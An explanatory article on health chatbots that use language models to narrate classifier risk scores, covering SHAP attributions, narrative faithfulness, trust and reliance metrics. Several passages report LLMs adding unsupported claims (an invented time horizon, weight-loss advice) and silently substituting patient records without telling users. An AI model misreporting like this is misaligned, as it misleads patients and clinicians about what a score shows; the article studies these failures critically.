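# Health chatbots that explain risk predictions with language models: what the explanations reveal and how they affect trust

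## Risk scores, explanations and reliance: the basic ideas

A health chatbot is a program that answers health questions in ordinary language. Some health chatbots, and some tools that clinicians use, also estimate a person's chance of having or developing a disease. Usually, a statistical model calculates this chance from the person's data, and a separate large language model (LLM) then explains the result in a paragraph. An LLM produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The explanation can help readers understand a number they would otherwise misread or ignore, but it can also mislead them because the LLM did not calculate the risk.

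Later sections return to this invented example. A person enters their latest blood results, height, weight and exercise habits into a health app. The chatbot replies that their risk of developing type 2 diabetes is 27%, compared with an average of 12%. It says that their high blood glucose and high body mass index (BMI, weight in relation to height) raise their risk, and that regular exercise partly offsets this.

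### The parts of the system

The 27% comes from a classifier, a trained model that turns a person's data into a category or a probability. Developers build one by giving a learning algorithm the records of many people whose outcomes they already know. The algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as it can manage. Each input, such as glucose or BMI, is a feature, and the probability for one person is that person's risk score. Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, built a typical example from a public set of diabetes records. They trained a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, on 80% of the records and tested it on the rest, where it was right 75% of the time. (Their classifier detects diabetes that a person already has, which is a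 slightly different task from forecasting it.)

A random forest can contain hundreds of trees, and nobody can read through them to find out why one person scored 27%. Researchers call such a model a black box, and they use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation after the model has made its prediction. This method takes one person's data and the prediction, and describes how the two relate. The explanation may be a rule or a comparable patient, but it is usually a feature attribution, which is a list of numbers showing how much each feature raised or lowered that prediction. SHAP, the most used attribution method, takes the difference between a person's score and the average score and divides it among the features, using a formula from game theory. For the invented user, the list might be +11 percentage points for glucose, +7 for BMI and −3 for exercise, which add up to the 15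 points between the average of 12% and the user's 27%.

The directions of the effects in this example are realistic. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) applied SHAP to a diabetes classifier on data from outside its training set and found that higher BMI raised the predicted risk and physical activity lowered it.

In the last step, the LLM receives the risk score, the attribution and usually the person's feature values, and writes the narrative, the paragraph that the user reads. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) distinguishes a narrative, which arranges the numbers into a story with causes and effects, from a description, which only restates them in prose. The chatbot's "because" and "offset" express such causal links, but the attribution itself contains only three numbers with plus or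 minus signs.

### Why developers add text

Raw attributions are hard for anyone without training to understand because of the units they use. *Interpretable Machine Learning Framework for Diabetes Prediction* includes a chart for one high-risk patient with +0.45 for glucose, +0.23 for BMI, +0.18 for age and a final score of 1.21, which corresponds to a probability of 77%. To get from 1.21 to 77%, a reader has to recognise that the score is a logarithm of odds, work out that the odds are about 3.35 to 1, and divide 3.35 by 4.35. A patient who does not know this could easily take +0.45 to mean 45 percentage points. Van den Bulck and colleagues make the same point about credit decisions, where a rejected applicant cannot be expected to know what a SHAP value of +0.135 means.

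Better charts help people understand risk scores only somewhat. Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026), in *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, gave 15 people a diabetes risk display with sample patient data. A bar chart compared the score with the population average, and a second chart broke the score down by feature. Some participants could not tell whether the percentage meant diabetes now or diabetes later, or whether it covered ten years or a lifetime. One said that "to the average person" the feature chart "is not helpful at all". Most participants had a background in science or technology, so the general public would probably struggle more.

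*A Mobile Application Front-End for Presenting Explainable AI Results in Diabetes Risk* (Willson, Radityo and colleagues, 2026) describes a real app similar to the invented one, designed for Indonesian users. In the paper's survey of 183 people, simple pie and bar charts scored well above the standard charts from attribution software, and 85.2% of respondents called narrative text essential. The app therefore uses the LLM GPT-4o to write two or three sentences about each factor. Twelve people tried the prototype and rated the clarity of the text at 4.50 out of 5, compared with 3.75 for either chart. The group was small and rated its own comprehension, which is weaker evidence than testing it.

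Willson and colleagues convert SHAP values into percentages by ignoring the plus and minus signs and dividing each value by the total. For the invented user, this gives glucose 52%, BMI 33% and exercise 14%. These percentages don't show that exercise lowered the risk, so the app relies on colour and the LLM's sentences to show whether each factor raised or lowered it.

One study tested comprehension directly and found some evidence that narrative explanations improve it. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) used the LLM GPT-4 to turn SHAP values into short stories. Readers answered questions about a credit-scoring model correctly more often with a story than with a SHAP chart. But *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), which summarizes that work, reports that the stories made no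 difference to whether readers' decisions agreed with the AI's. Understanding an explanation and acting on it are separate outcomes, so a study that measures only one cannot establish the other.

### Four questions a reader may have in mind

A chatbot might tell someone that their diabetes risk is 27% because of their glucose and BMI. They may read this as a statement about what the classifier used, whether the score is right, what causes diabetes, or what they should do. The attribution behind the message is direct evidence only of what the classifier used.

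Even there, the reader depends on the explanation's faithfulness, meaning its agreement with what it is supposed to describe. A narrative may misreport the attribution, for instance by listing exercise among the factors that raised the risk, or it may correctly repeat an attribution that describes the classifier poorly. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how reasonable an explanation seems to people, and from utility, which is whether it helps them reach their goal. Plausibility is a bad guide to faithfulness in the diabetes case. Most people have heard that blood sugar and weight matter for diabetes, so the chatbot's message would sound sensible whatever the classifier had done with the data. Developers often aim for plausibility. Martens and colleagues, for example, prompted GPT-4 to write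 a plausible, fluent story about why the model could have made its prediction.

A probability score should be judged by the classifier's calibration across many people. If the classifier is well calibrated, about 27 of every 100 people who score 27% will develop diabetes within the stated period. No single user can check this from their own life, because staying healthy and falling ill are both compatible with a score of 27%. An explanation does not show whether the prediction is correct either, since an attribution method can produce a list of numbers for a wrong prediction as readily as for a correct one, and an LLM can write a fluent paragraph about both. In the test by Mannocci and colleagues, 36% of the people whom the classifier labelled diabetic did not have diabetes, and the classifier missed 31% of those who did.

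A classifier uses any pattern that helps it predict, whether or not the pattern reflects what causes the disease. For example, it might learn that people with many past glucose tests have a higher risk of diabetes. The tests don't cause diabetes, but doctors order them for patients they already worry about. In a study by Ngai and colleagues, the predicted risk sometimes went up when participants lowered the weight on the display. The researchers point out that the display changed weight without changing related values such as cholesterol, which can produce a combination unlike anything in the training data. A narrative reporting that lower weight had raised the person's score would have described the classifier accurately while badly misleading the reader about diabetes.

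Users often most want to know what to do. Several of Ngai and colleagues' participants complained that the display gave them no advice, and one came away only with the idea that "I should look into this more". The attribution cannot provide that advice. A value of +7 points for BMI describes how the score came about relative to the average. It does not mean that losing weight would cut this person's risk by 7 points, which would need evidence from studies of people who changed their weight. The sensible next step after a score of 27% may well be a proper blood test or a conversation with a doctor, and a list of features includes neither.

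### Trust and reliance

The harm from such a misreading depends on what the reader does next. Researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, stress that a person can have one without the other. In their example, a bank customer may distrust an adviser but still conclude that the advice is the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general but reject one particular suggestion. Similarly, one user of the diabetes app may think highly of it but never book a blood test, while another may doubt the 27% but book the test anyway because it costs little.

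Studies usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by recording what people do. A trust questionnaire alone can miss a change in reliance. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues on spotting fake hotel reviews, average trust was almost the same with and without explanations (4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale), but people who saw explanations took up correct advice more often.

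A record of behaviour is also incomplete without information on the quality of the advice. In a survey of 297 people by Yun and Bickmore (2025), 63 had used LLM chatbots for health information. Of those 63, 30 had followed the advice and 12 had cross-checked it. These figures don't show how many of the 30 were wise to follow it.

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, especially when the person would have been right alone. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, also include handing a task to a system when one should not. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice. Automation bias can lead to over-reliance. The European Union's AI Act, as consolidated in July 2026 in the European Commission's *Article 14* text, describes it as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's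 output. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lack of time and limited attention as other sources of over-reliance. They argue that LLMs add a further risk because their text sounds equally fluent and confident whether or not it is correct, so readers can mistake fluent writing for reliable advice.

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which is possible only if something distinguishes the wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues separate systematic errors from random ones, which follow no pattern that a person could notice. If all of a system's errors were random, the best policy would be to always follow its advice if it outperforms the person on average, and never if it does worse. Judging case by case helps only when some errors are detectable. An explanation therefore improves reliance if it makes wrong advice easier to recognise or right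 advice easier to accept, but not if it makes all advice equally convincing.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

To find out whether people rely appropriately, an experimenter needs to know what they would have decided alone. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have each participant answer first, then see the AI's advice, then give a final answer. With right and wrong as the only possibilities at each step, there are eight combinations. In four of them the advice merely confirms what the person already thought. The researchers leave these out, because a person who gives the same answer before and after matching advice may be relying on the AI or on themselves, and no observer can tell which. The remaining four look like this:

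| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Two rates summarise them. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often the person switches to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often the person keeps their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Both range from 0 to 100%, and higher is better.

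Suppose a person judges 100 cases, each with a yes-or-no answer. In 40 cases the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, and the person switches in 30 of them. RAIR is 30/40, or 75%. In 10 cases the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, and the person keeps the right answer in 4. RSR is 4/10, or 40%. Thirty answers change from wrong to right and six from right to wrong, a net gain of 24 correct answers. A study that reported only accuracy would show a clear improvement, but it would not show that the person gave up six of the ten correct answers that the AI contradicted.

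Suppose the person and the AI agree on the remaining 50 cases, correctly in 40 and wrongly in 10, and the person keeps those answers. The person would then score 50 unaided and 74 with advice, while the AI alone would score 80. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate in the full sense only when the person with advice outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone, so a score of 74 is too low. Someone who always knew when to switch would score 90. Someone who copied the AI every time would score 80, with a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%. The two rates should be read together because a person can achieve a perfect RAIR through blind compliance.

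The rates also measure a person's behaviour separately from the mix of cases they see. If the rates stayed at 75% and 40%, but there were 12 cases where only the AI was right at first and 40 where only the person was, the advice would add 9 correct answers and lose 24. However, RAIR and RSR don't account for how harmful each error is. In diabetes screening, giving up a plan to get a needed blood test is usually worse than getting an unnecessary one.

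Researchers have not settled on these measures. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, of which 10 used RAIR and 9 used RSR. Many of the others use an older measure that also counts people as over-relying if they were wrong before receiving wrong advice and stayed wrong afterward. Over-reliance figures from two studies may therefore measure different things. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks far removed from medicine.

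RAIR and RSR are hard to apply directly to the invented diabetes case. The user of a real app does not write down their own estimate before seeing the 27%, so there is no first answer to compare with. The 27% is also neither right nor wrong for one person, so a researcher would have to turn it into a decision with a correct answer, such as whether a set of test results already meets the definition of diabetes. Medical studies that use the two rates tend to choose questions of this kind. For example, in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians skin-disease questions with a single best answer, and measured a RAIR of 64.3% and an RSR of 64.6%.

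## How the explanation is produced, from patient data to paragraph

An LLM that explains a risk score draws on its training and on the prompt, the text that the developers' software sends it. Its training data contains a lot about diabetes but almost never anything about the classifier in a particular health app. The LLM can therefore describe the classifier reliably only from information in the prompt, and developers differ widely in what they put there.

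### Four arrangements

In an attribution-to-text system, software runs the classifier and the attribution method, and the LLM turns their output into a narrative. In a tool-calling system, the LLM requests those runs itself, depending on what the user asks. In a prediction-only system, the LLM receives the patient's data and the score and has to supply the reasons. Developers can also omit the classifier and ask the LLM for both the probability and the explanation.

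| Arrangement | What the LLM receives | What this reveals about the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution-to-text | The score, the feature attribution and usually the patient's data | How much each listed feature moved this score, if the attribution is faithful |
| Tool-calling | The question, and usually the results of the tools it calls | The same, plus scores for altered data, accuracy figures and the developers' own description |
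| Prediction-only | The patient's data and the score | The score, but nothing about how the classifier reached it |
| LLM as classifier | The patient's data | No separate classifier exists, and the LLM's stated reasons are not a record of its calculation |

In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction-only arrangement in intensive care. They gave an LLM a patient's measurements from the first 24 hours and a classifier's estimate of the probability of death, but no attribution. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) includes prompts that use the LLM as the classifier. These prompts ask for a short explanation and then a number between 0 and 1 for a person's chance of heart disease or stroke.

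All four arrangements can produce the same paragraph about glucose and BMI, so a user cannot tell from the text which one produced it. Some systems also combine them. In Mannocci and colleagues' system, an LLM rewords the explanation of a random forest's prediction and also makes its own classification of the patient using retrieved medical texts. The software shows the LLM's own explanation only when the LLM's label matches the forest's, which happened for 82% of test patients. This rule probably removes some bad explanations, but two models can reach the same label for different reasons, so the text may still not describe how the forest made its prediction.

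### From attribution to text: psychiatric emergency returns

*Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes an attribution-to-text system that predicts whether a psychiatric patient will return to the emergency department within 30 days. The data cover 42,464 visits by 27,904 adults to one medical centre in the southern United States between 2018 and 2022, and 26.6% of the visits were followed by a return.

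An LLM does some of the work before the classifier runs. LLaMA 3 reads free-text entries and sorts them into fixed categories, such as "pain" or "psychiatric" for the main complaint and "homeless" or "family support" for the living situation. XGBoost, a classifier that builds a series of decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it, then calculates the chance of a return from these categories and from structured data such as age, insurance and recent visits. SHAP then produces the attribution, and software assembles a prompt from four sources:

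- Cohort statistics, such as the share of patients who use tobacco (35.52%) and the average number of visits in the past two months (1.03).
- The SHAP values, ranked by size and with their directions.
- The probability thresholds that separate low risk from high risk.
- The patient's own characteristics, which are the same features that the classifier used.

An LLM uses these to write a narrative for the clinician. In the paper's example, the main reason given for the raised risk is that the patient has made four visits in two months, well above the average of 1.03.

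Only part of that statement comes from SHAP. The comparison with the average comes from the cohort statistics, and whether the risk counts as "high" depends on thresholds the developers chose. This extra material makes the attribution easier to read, but it can also lead to errors. For example, a patient's heart rate could be far from average and still hardly affect the score, and an LLM with both facts in its prompt might present the heart rate as a reason for the score.

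Ahmed and colleagues write that the LLM only rephrases existing outputs and adds no clinical insights. They also write that the narratives link the patient's features to established medical knowledge. None of the four sources is medical literature, so any such link must come from the LLM's training.

Mistakes can also enter before the classifier runs. LLaMA 3 sorted the alcohol and tobacco entries correctly 95% of the time, but the home environment entries only 63%. If it wrongly labels a patient as homeless, the score changes, the SHAP values correctly reflect the change, and the narrative lists homelessness as a factor. The clinician then reads something false about the patient, even though every step after the first worked as intended.

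Gaps in the records cause a related problem. The exercise entry was unclear or missing for 60% of visits, and such "unclear" categories were among the features that influenced the scores most. The researchers warn that these categories probably reflect how thoroughly staff filled in the record, and say that an explanation should make this clear.

The paper concludes that its approach "substantially enhanced interpretability". In the main test behind this claim, a medical student and a graduate student in informatics compared 100 randomly chosen narratives with the patients' records, the cohort statistics and the SHAP values. Both found 99 narratives free of errors, and the remaining one gave a figure as 92 instead of 93. This is good evidence that the LLM reported its inputs accurately. But interpretability depends on whether clinicians understand a prediction better with the narrative than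 with a SHAP chart, which the check did not test. The researchers acknowledge that they did not formally evaluate the effect on clinicians' trust or decisions.

Such an evaluation would be valuable because the classifier flagged only 34% of the patients who came back. For the other 66%, the narrative would have explained, perhaps quite accurately, why the classifier rated their risk as low.

### The prompt, and what the LLM adds to it

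Some systems send the LLM much less. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* describes a heart-rhythm monitor whose prompts contain the predicted label, the classifier's confidence, the SHAP base value (the average prediction from which the attribution starts), and the name, measured value, SHAP value and direction of each top feature. The system in *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support* gives the LLM only structured model outputs, including probabilities and SHAP contributions, and instructs it not to add diagnoses, treatment recommendations or causal inferences.

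Giving the LLM only the most influential features makes the explanation easier to write but leaves out part of what drove the prediction. *HepDecide*, a prototype for liver disease, passes on the five features with the largest SHAP values. In its three models, these accounted for 58–73% of the total attribution on average, and the LLM did not receive the rest. The SHAP values also describe each model before calibration, which adjusts probabilities to match observed frequencies. If users see the adjusted probability, the contributions will not add up to it.

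For the invented diabetes user, a prompt of this kind might read:

> Explain this prediction to the user in plain language. Use only the information below.
>
> Prediction: 27% chance of developing type 2 diabetes. Average prediction: 12%.
>
> Fasting glucose: 6.4 mmol/L, +11 points (raises the risk).
>
> Body mass index: 31, +7 points (raises the risk).
>
> Exercise: 3 sessions a week, −3 points (lowers the risk).

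The LLM might produce these six sentences:

| Sentence in the narrative | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Your risk of developing type 2 diabetes in the next ten years is 27%, compared with an average of 12%. | The classifier's score and the average, but the LLM added "in the next ten years" |
| The biggest factor was your fasting glucose of 6.4 mmol/L, which added 11 points. | The attribution |
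| A level this high often means that the body is becoming resistant to insulin. | Added by the LLM |
| Your BMI of 31 added 7 points, because excess weight makes insulin less effective. | The attribution up to the comma, and the LLM after it |
| Your three exercise sessions a week took off 3 points. | The attribution |
| Losing some weight would bring your risk down. | Added by the LLM |

The remarks about insulin are medically reasonable and might help the user. But they explain the disease, and a reader will probably take them as an explanation of the classifier's score because they appear among sentences about it. The language model guessed the ten-year period, since the prompt gave none. If the classifier predicts risk over five years, the user has been told the wrong risk. The advice about weight may also be sound, but the +7 points for BMI are not evidence for it.

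Real narratives contain similar additions. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) prints a sample narrative about a classifier trained on blood tests from hepatitis C patients and blood donors. The narrative includes a remark beside one test's contribution that it often relates to alcohol use or bile duct problems, and its entry for cholesterol mentions heart disease. SHAP values contain neither fact. A prompt instruction to use only the supplied information discourages such additions, but nothing enforces it unless the developers build a separate check.

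### Letting the LLM run the classifier

A single narrative cannot answer questions that its prompt did not anticipate. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presented an early dialogue system for answering such questions. TalkToModel's language model only translates the user's question into a formal command. In one sample dialogue, a user asks what a diabetes classifier predicts for patients over 30, and what would happen if their BMI rose by 10. The software selects those patients, runs the classifier, raises each patient's BMI and runs the classifier again. The share predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%, and the software reports both figures using a fixed template.

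Because the template controls the wording, the language model cannot invent a number. It can still misread the question, in which case the user gets a correct answer to a different question. The best version translated 76.8% of the test questions about diabetes exactly right. Slack and colleagues also asked 45 healthcare workers to answer questions about the classifier, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for one prediction. On the questions they completed, they were right 91.8% of the time with TalkToModel and 66.1% with a dashboard of charts. The study did not cover decisions about patients.

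Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar (2025), in *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models*, gave the LLM a larger role. They connected GPT-4 to a cardiovascular risk classifier built with AutoPrognosis, a program that automates much of the development of medical prediction models. The LLM's other tools include SHAP and a document about how the developers built the model. The prompt describes each tool, when to use it, and its inputs and outputs. When the LLM requests a tool, the software runs it and returns the result, and the LLM then either requests another tool or writes its answer.

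In one example conversation, a clinician asks which variables the score uses, how the method works and whose data went into it. The LLM takes these answers from the document, so they are as reliable as the developers' description. In another, the clinician asks for a patient's risk, and the classifier returns 4.2%. When the clinician asks why, the LLM calls SHAP and writes that age and a family history of cardiovascular disease contributed most. Being a woman, not smoking and having low lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood, lowered the risk.

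An LLM without access to SHAP could have written much the same list, because these are all well-known influences on heart disease. The interface therefore has a "source" function that shows whether the LLM used a tool, which one, and with what input. A clinician can use it to confirm that SHAP ran, but would still need to see SHAP's output to know that the LLM reported it correctly.

The researchers tested the approach with 127 questions centred on QRisk3, a heart-risk calculator that British guidelines recommend. GPT-4 answered 126 correctly with tools and 56 without them. When asked ten times to list the calculator's 21 features, GPT-4 without tools left out at least one every time, and nine times it added features the calculator doesn't use, such as asthma. The researchers acknowledge that they did not rigorously test badly posed questions, and they describe studies with clinicians as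 a critical next step.

Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, returned to fixed templates for a heart-disease classifier, but with newer LLMs. The LLM chooses the tools and describes what it is about to do. It never receives the results, which go straight to the user's screen. This keeps patient records away from the company that runs the LLM and prevents the LLM from misreporting a SHAP value. The LLM can still choose the wrong tools or inputs. On 343 test requests, the best of six LLMs got both right 89.8% of the time. When a request did not identify a patient, two of the LLMs sometimes used patient 0 or patient 1 without notifying the user.

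Five people with healthcare backgrounds tried the system. When asked to describe the model behind the predictions, one named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the LLM that ran the chat, but the predictions came from a small decision tree. Someone who makes this mistake might judge the risk score by how well the chatbot writes.

### Adding published evidence

Samimi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Visual-Conversational Interface for Evidence-Based Explanation of Diabetes Risk Prediction*, combined charts and a chatbot with medical literature. Their classifier, trained and tested on 768 records, was right 73.3% of the time. A help button beside each feature brings up published evidence about its importance for diabetes and its normal and diagnostic ranges. An LLM gathered the references, and the researchers checked them by hand and stored them. A user who asks for evidence therefore gets a verified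 reference and not one that the LLM has made up on the spot. (GutGPT, an earlier clinical interface, also cites guidelines.)

These references are evidence about diabetes, so a study showing that people with high glucose often develop the disease would be just as true if the classifier ignored glucose. For the invented user, a link to that study would make "+11 points for glucose" look well founded even if that number were wrong. Samimi and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier learned only from patient data, and that the literature can support or oppose a prediction without explaining how the classifier arrived at it.

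The interface also compares medical ranges with "AI-observed ranges". Each of these is the middle half of a feature's values among everyone with the same predicted label. The researchers use them for features that a separate analysis has already ranked as important, but the calculation would produce a range for any feature, including one that the classifier ignored. The ranges describe the people who received a prediction and give little information about how the classifier used their values. The researchers also tried wider ranges and chose the middle half partly because it was the largest range that matched the medical ranges well, so some of the agreement that users see is a result of that choice.

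This affects how to read the user study, in which 30 healthcare professionals tried the interface. Seventeen said that the overlap between the two kinds of range increased their confidence, and 28 said that the evidence built trust. Average trust ratings rose from 3.37 in the first task to 3.88 in the last. The paper concludes that scientific evidence "calibrated trust", but the study relied on ratings, comments and usage logs, and did not test whether participants trusted correct predictions more than wrong ones.

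### Follow-up questions

A chatbot that answers follow-up questions needs a longer prompt. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues use such a prompt for conversations about credit and diabetes risk. It contains the person's data and prediction, an explanation such as a SHAP summary, any relevant earlier parts of the conversation, and the new question. It also instructs the LLM to rely only on this information. This approach can work when the prompt contains the answer, although the LLM sometimes got the direction of SHAP values wrong.

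The diabetes user might first ask which factor mattered most, and the prompt contains the answer. They might then ask why glucose counted for more than weight. The attribution shows how much each contributed to the score, but the reason lies in patterns the classifier learned from its training records. The LLM can reply that it has no answer, or it can explain how glucose relates to diabetes, which sounds like an answer but describes the body rather than the classifier. If the user asks what would happen if they lost five kilos, answering requires running the classifier again. A tool-calling system can do this, but the new score would show only how the classifier responds to a lower weight. Neither the classifier nor SHAP can determine whether the user needs medication.

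In the study by Samimi and colleagues, users asked for an explanation of the model in 30% of chat questions, about features in 21%, and for recommendations in 23%. The software compares each question with a list of supported operations. If it finds a close match, it runs the corresponding analysis. Otherwise it passes the question to Claude Haiku, a general LLM, along with the patient's values, the recent conversation and the contents of the current chart. Both kinds of answer appear in the same chat panel.

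To produce recommendations, the software in that interface looks for changes to the patient's values that would reverse the classifier's prediction, removes impossible ones such as a lower age, and divides large changes into smaller steps. The chatbot then writes dated actions for each step. Medical guidelines inform the process, but the changes that would reverse the prediction may not be the ones that would help the patient. Twenty-six of the 30 professionals found the recommendations too generic.

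Barbu and colleagues included 25 requests that the LLMs should have refused because none of the available tools could serve them. The best LLM handled 92% of these correctly, and two others handled 64%. Some LLMs responded to questions about treatment or prognosis by running several explanation tools for the patient. A user who asked about treatment would then see a list of SHAP values and might well mistake it for an answer.

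The LLM's earlier answers can also influence later ones. In the invented case, a prompt that includes the conversation so far would contain the LLM's own claim that losing some weight would lower the risk. If the user then asks how much weight to lose, an instruction to use only the supplied information would no longer exclude that claim, because it is now part of that information.

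## What a feature attribution shows about a classifier, and what it omits

Even if the LLM repeats every number in the attribution correctly, its narrative lacks whatever the attribution leaves out. The way SHAP calculates the numbers helps show what is missing.

### How SHAP divides a score

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate the rule with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. Each employee's share is the average amount by which profit rises when they join, taken over every group of colleagues they could join. In SHAP, features replace the employees and the risk score replaces the profit. The contribution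 of feature $i$ is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

- $\phi_i$ is the contribution itself, such as +7 points for BMI.
- $F$ is the set of all features, and $|F|$ is how many there are.
- $S$ is any group of features that leaves out $i$, including the empty group, and $|S|$ is its size.
- $v(S)$ is the average score the classifier gives when only this person's values for the features in $S$ are known.
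- The square bracket is the change in that score when feature $i$ joins the group.
- The fraction is a weight. If the features arrived one at a time in random order, it would be the chance that exactly the members of $S$ arrived before $i$. (The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.)

The contributions always add up to the score:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i \in F} \phi_i$$

A person's score $f(x)$ equals the baseline $\phi_0$, which is the average score when no feature is known, plus the attributions of all the features. Lundberg and Lee call this additivity property local accuracy. They proved that only the Shapley formula satisfies it along with two other conditions: a missing feature must receive an attribution of zero, and a feature's attribution must not decrease if the classifier changes so that the feature matters more.

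Suppose the developers of the invented diabetes app retrain its classifier. The user's score is still 27% and the average is still 12%, but the attribution changes from +11, +7 and −3 to +12, +7 and −4. The new classifier gives 12% with no feature known, 20% with glucose alone, 15% with BMI alone and 31% with both. Exercise subtracts 4 points from each of these. The contribution of BMI then comes from four comparisons:

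| Features already known | Score without BMI | Score with BMI | Change | Weight | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 15% | +3 | 1/3 | 1.00 |
| Glucose | 20% | 31% | +11 | 1/6 | 1.83 |
| Exercise | 8% | 11% | +3 | 1/6 | 0.50 |
| Glucose and exercise | 16% | 27% | +11 | 1/3 | 3.67 |

The last column adds up to 7. For glucose, the same calculation averages a change of 8 points when BMI is unknown and 16 points when it is known, which gives 12. Exercise contributes −4 in every comparison. Adding the baseline and the contributions gives 12 + 12 + 7 − 4 = 27.

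The old list of +11, +7 and −3 also brings the total to 27%, so a correct total doesn't show that the split is correct.

The statement "BMI added 7 points" also omits the interaction between BMI and glucose. BMI doesn't add 7 points in any of the four comparisons. It adds 3 when glucose is unknown and 11 when the classifier is given the person's high glucose value. Glucose alone adds 8 points and BMI alone adds 3, but together they add 19. SHAP splits the extra 8 points, which come from the interaction, equally between the two features. A more informative explanation would be that this person's BMI matters mainly because their glucose is also high, but an LLM cannot get that from the three numbers. Software can calculate interaction values separately, but developers would have to include them in the prompt.

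Calculating Shapley values for three features requires only eight combinations, but the 21 features of the QRisk3 heart calculator would require more than two million, so most software uses shortcuts. Chen and colleagues counted 24 algorithms for estimating Shapley values. Some are exact for particular kinds of classifier, such as decision trees, while others use random samples and can give slightly different numbers for the same person each time they run.

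### Comparison populations and correlated features

Most classifiers cannot run when a value such as BMI is missing. To calculate $v(S)$, the software usually replaces the missing values with values from other people's records, runs the classifier on each combination and averages the results. The attribution therefore depends on whose records the developers use.

For a simple linear model with unrelated features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's contribution equals its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average. Suppose each unit of BMI adds one percentage point to the risk, and the user's BMI is 31. BMI contributes +5 points compared with a general population whose average BMI is 26, but −5 points compared with patients at an obesity clinic whose average is 36. A chatbot could correctly tell this user either that their BMI raised their risk or that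 it lowered it, so it needs to name the comparison group. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) adds that the "average" patient in a dataset may not resemble a typical one.

The way developers code the data can change a feature's attribution. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with a row of zeros as the comparison. A man's gender contributes nothing if male is coded as 0 but contributes −10 if male is coded as 1, although the model and the man are the same.

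*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of replacing one feature's exact values with ranges, as an app might do by recording BMI as "overweight" or "obese", while keeping the classifier fixed. In 45–94% of cases, depending on the condition, the SHAP values changed a lot but the predicted class stayed the same. The ranking of the features hardly changed. This suggests that a chatbot can more safely write "glucose mattered most" than "glucose added 12 points".

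When features are correlated, an attribution also depends on how developers fill in missing values. People with a high BMI, for example, usually also weigh a lot. If only BMI is known, marginal SHAP fills in weight without regard to BMI, so it may combine a BMI of 31 with the weight of a very thin person. Conditional SHAP, the other common method, uses only weights that fit the known BMI. Chen and colleagues explain that the marginal method can show which of the two features the classifier's formula uses, though it tests the classifier on unrealistic people. The conditional method avoids unrealistic combinations but spreads the contribution across related features, including ones the classifier does not use. In one model they cite for predicting death, conditional SHAP gave BMI high importance even though the model did not use it, because BMI is related to arm circumference and blood pressure,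 which the model did use.

A narrative for that model might say that the patient's BMI raised their risk. This would faithfully report the attribution, even though BMI was never an input to the classifier. For classifiers built from decision trees, developers can use either a marginal or a conditional version of SHAP, and a user who reads "based on SHAP" cannot tell which version the developers chose.

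### Causes, correctness and advice

The Finnish Diabetes Risk Score, a questionnaire that health services use, has eight questions, including one on whether a person takes medication for high blood pressure. A classifier with the same input might attribute +2 points to the medication. As with the count of past glucose tests, this doesn't mean that the medication causes diabetes, and a reader who stopped taking it to lower the score could endanger themselves. *To explain or not to explain* warns that clinicians, too, might wrongly assume that an association in an explanation is causal.

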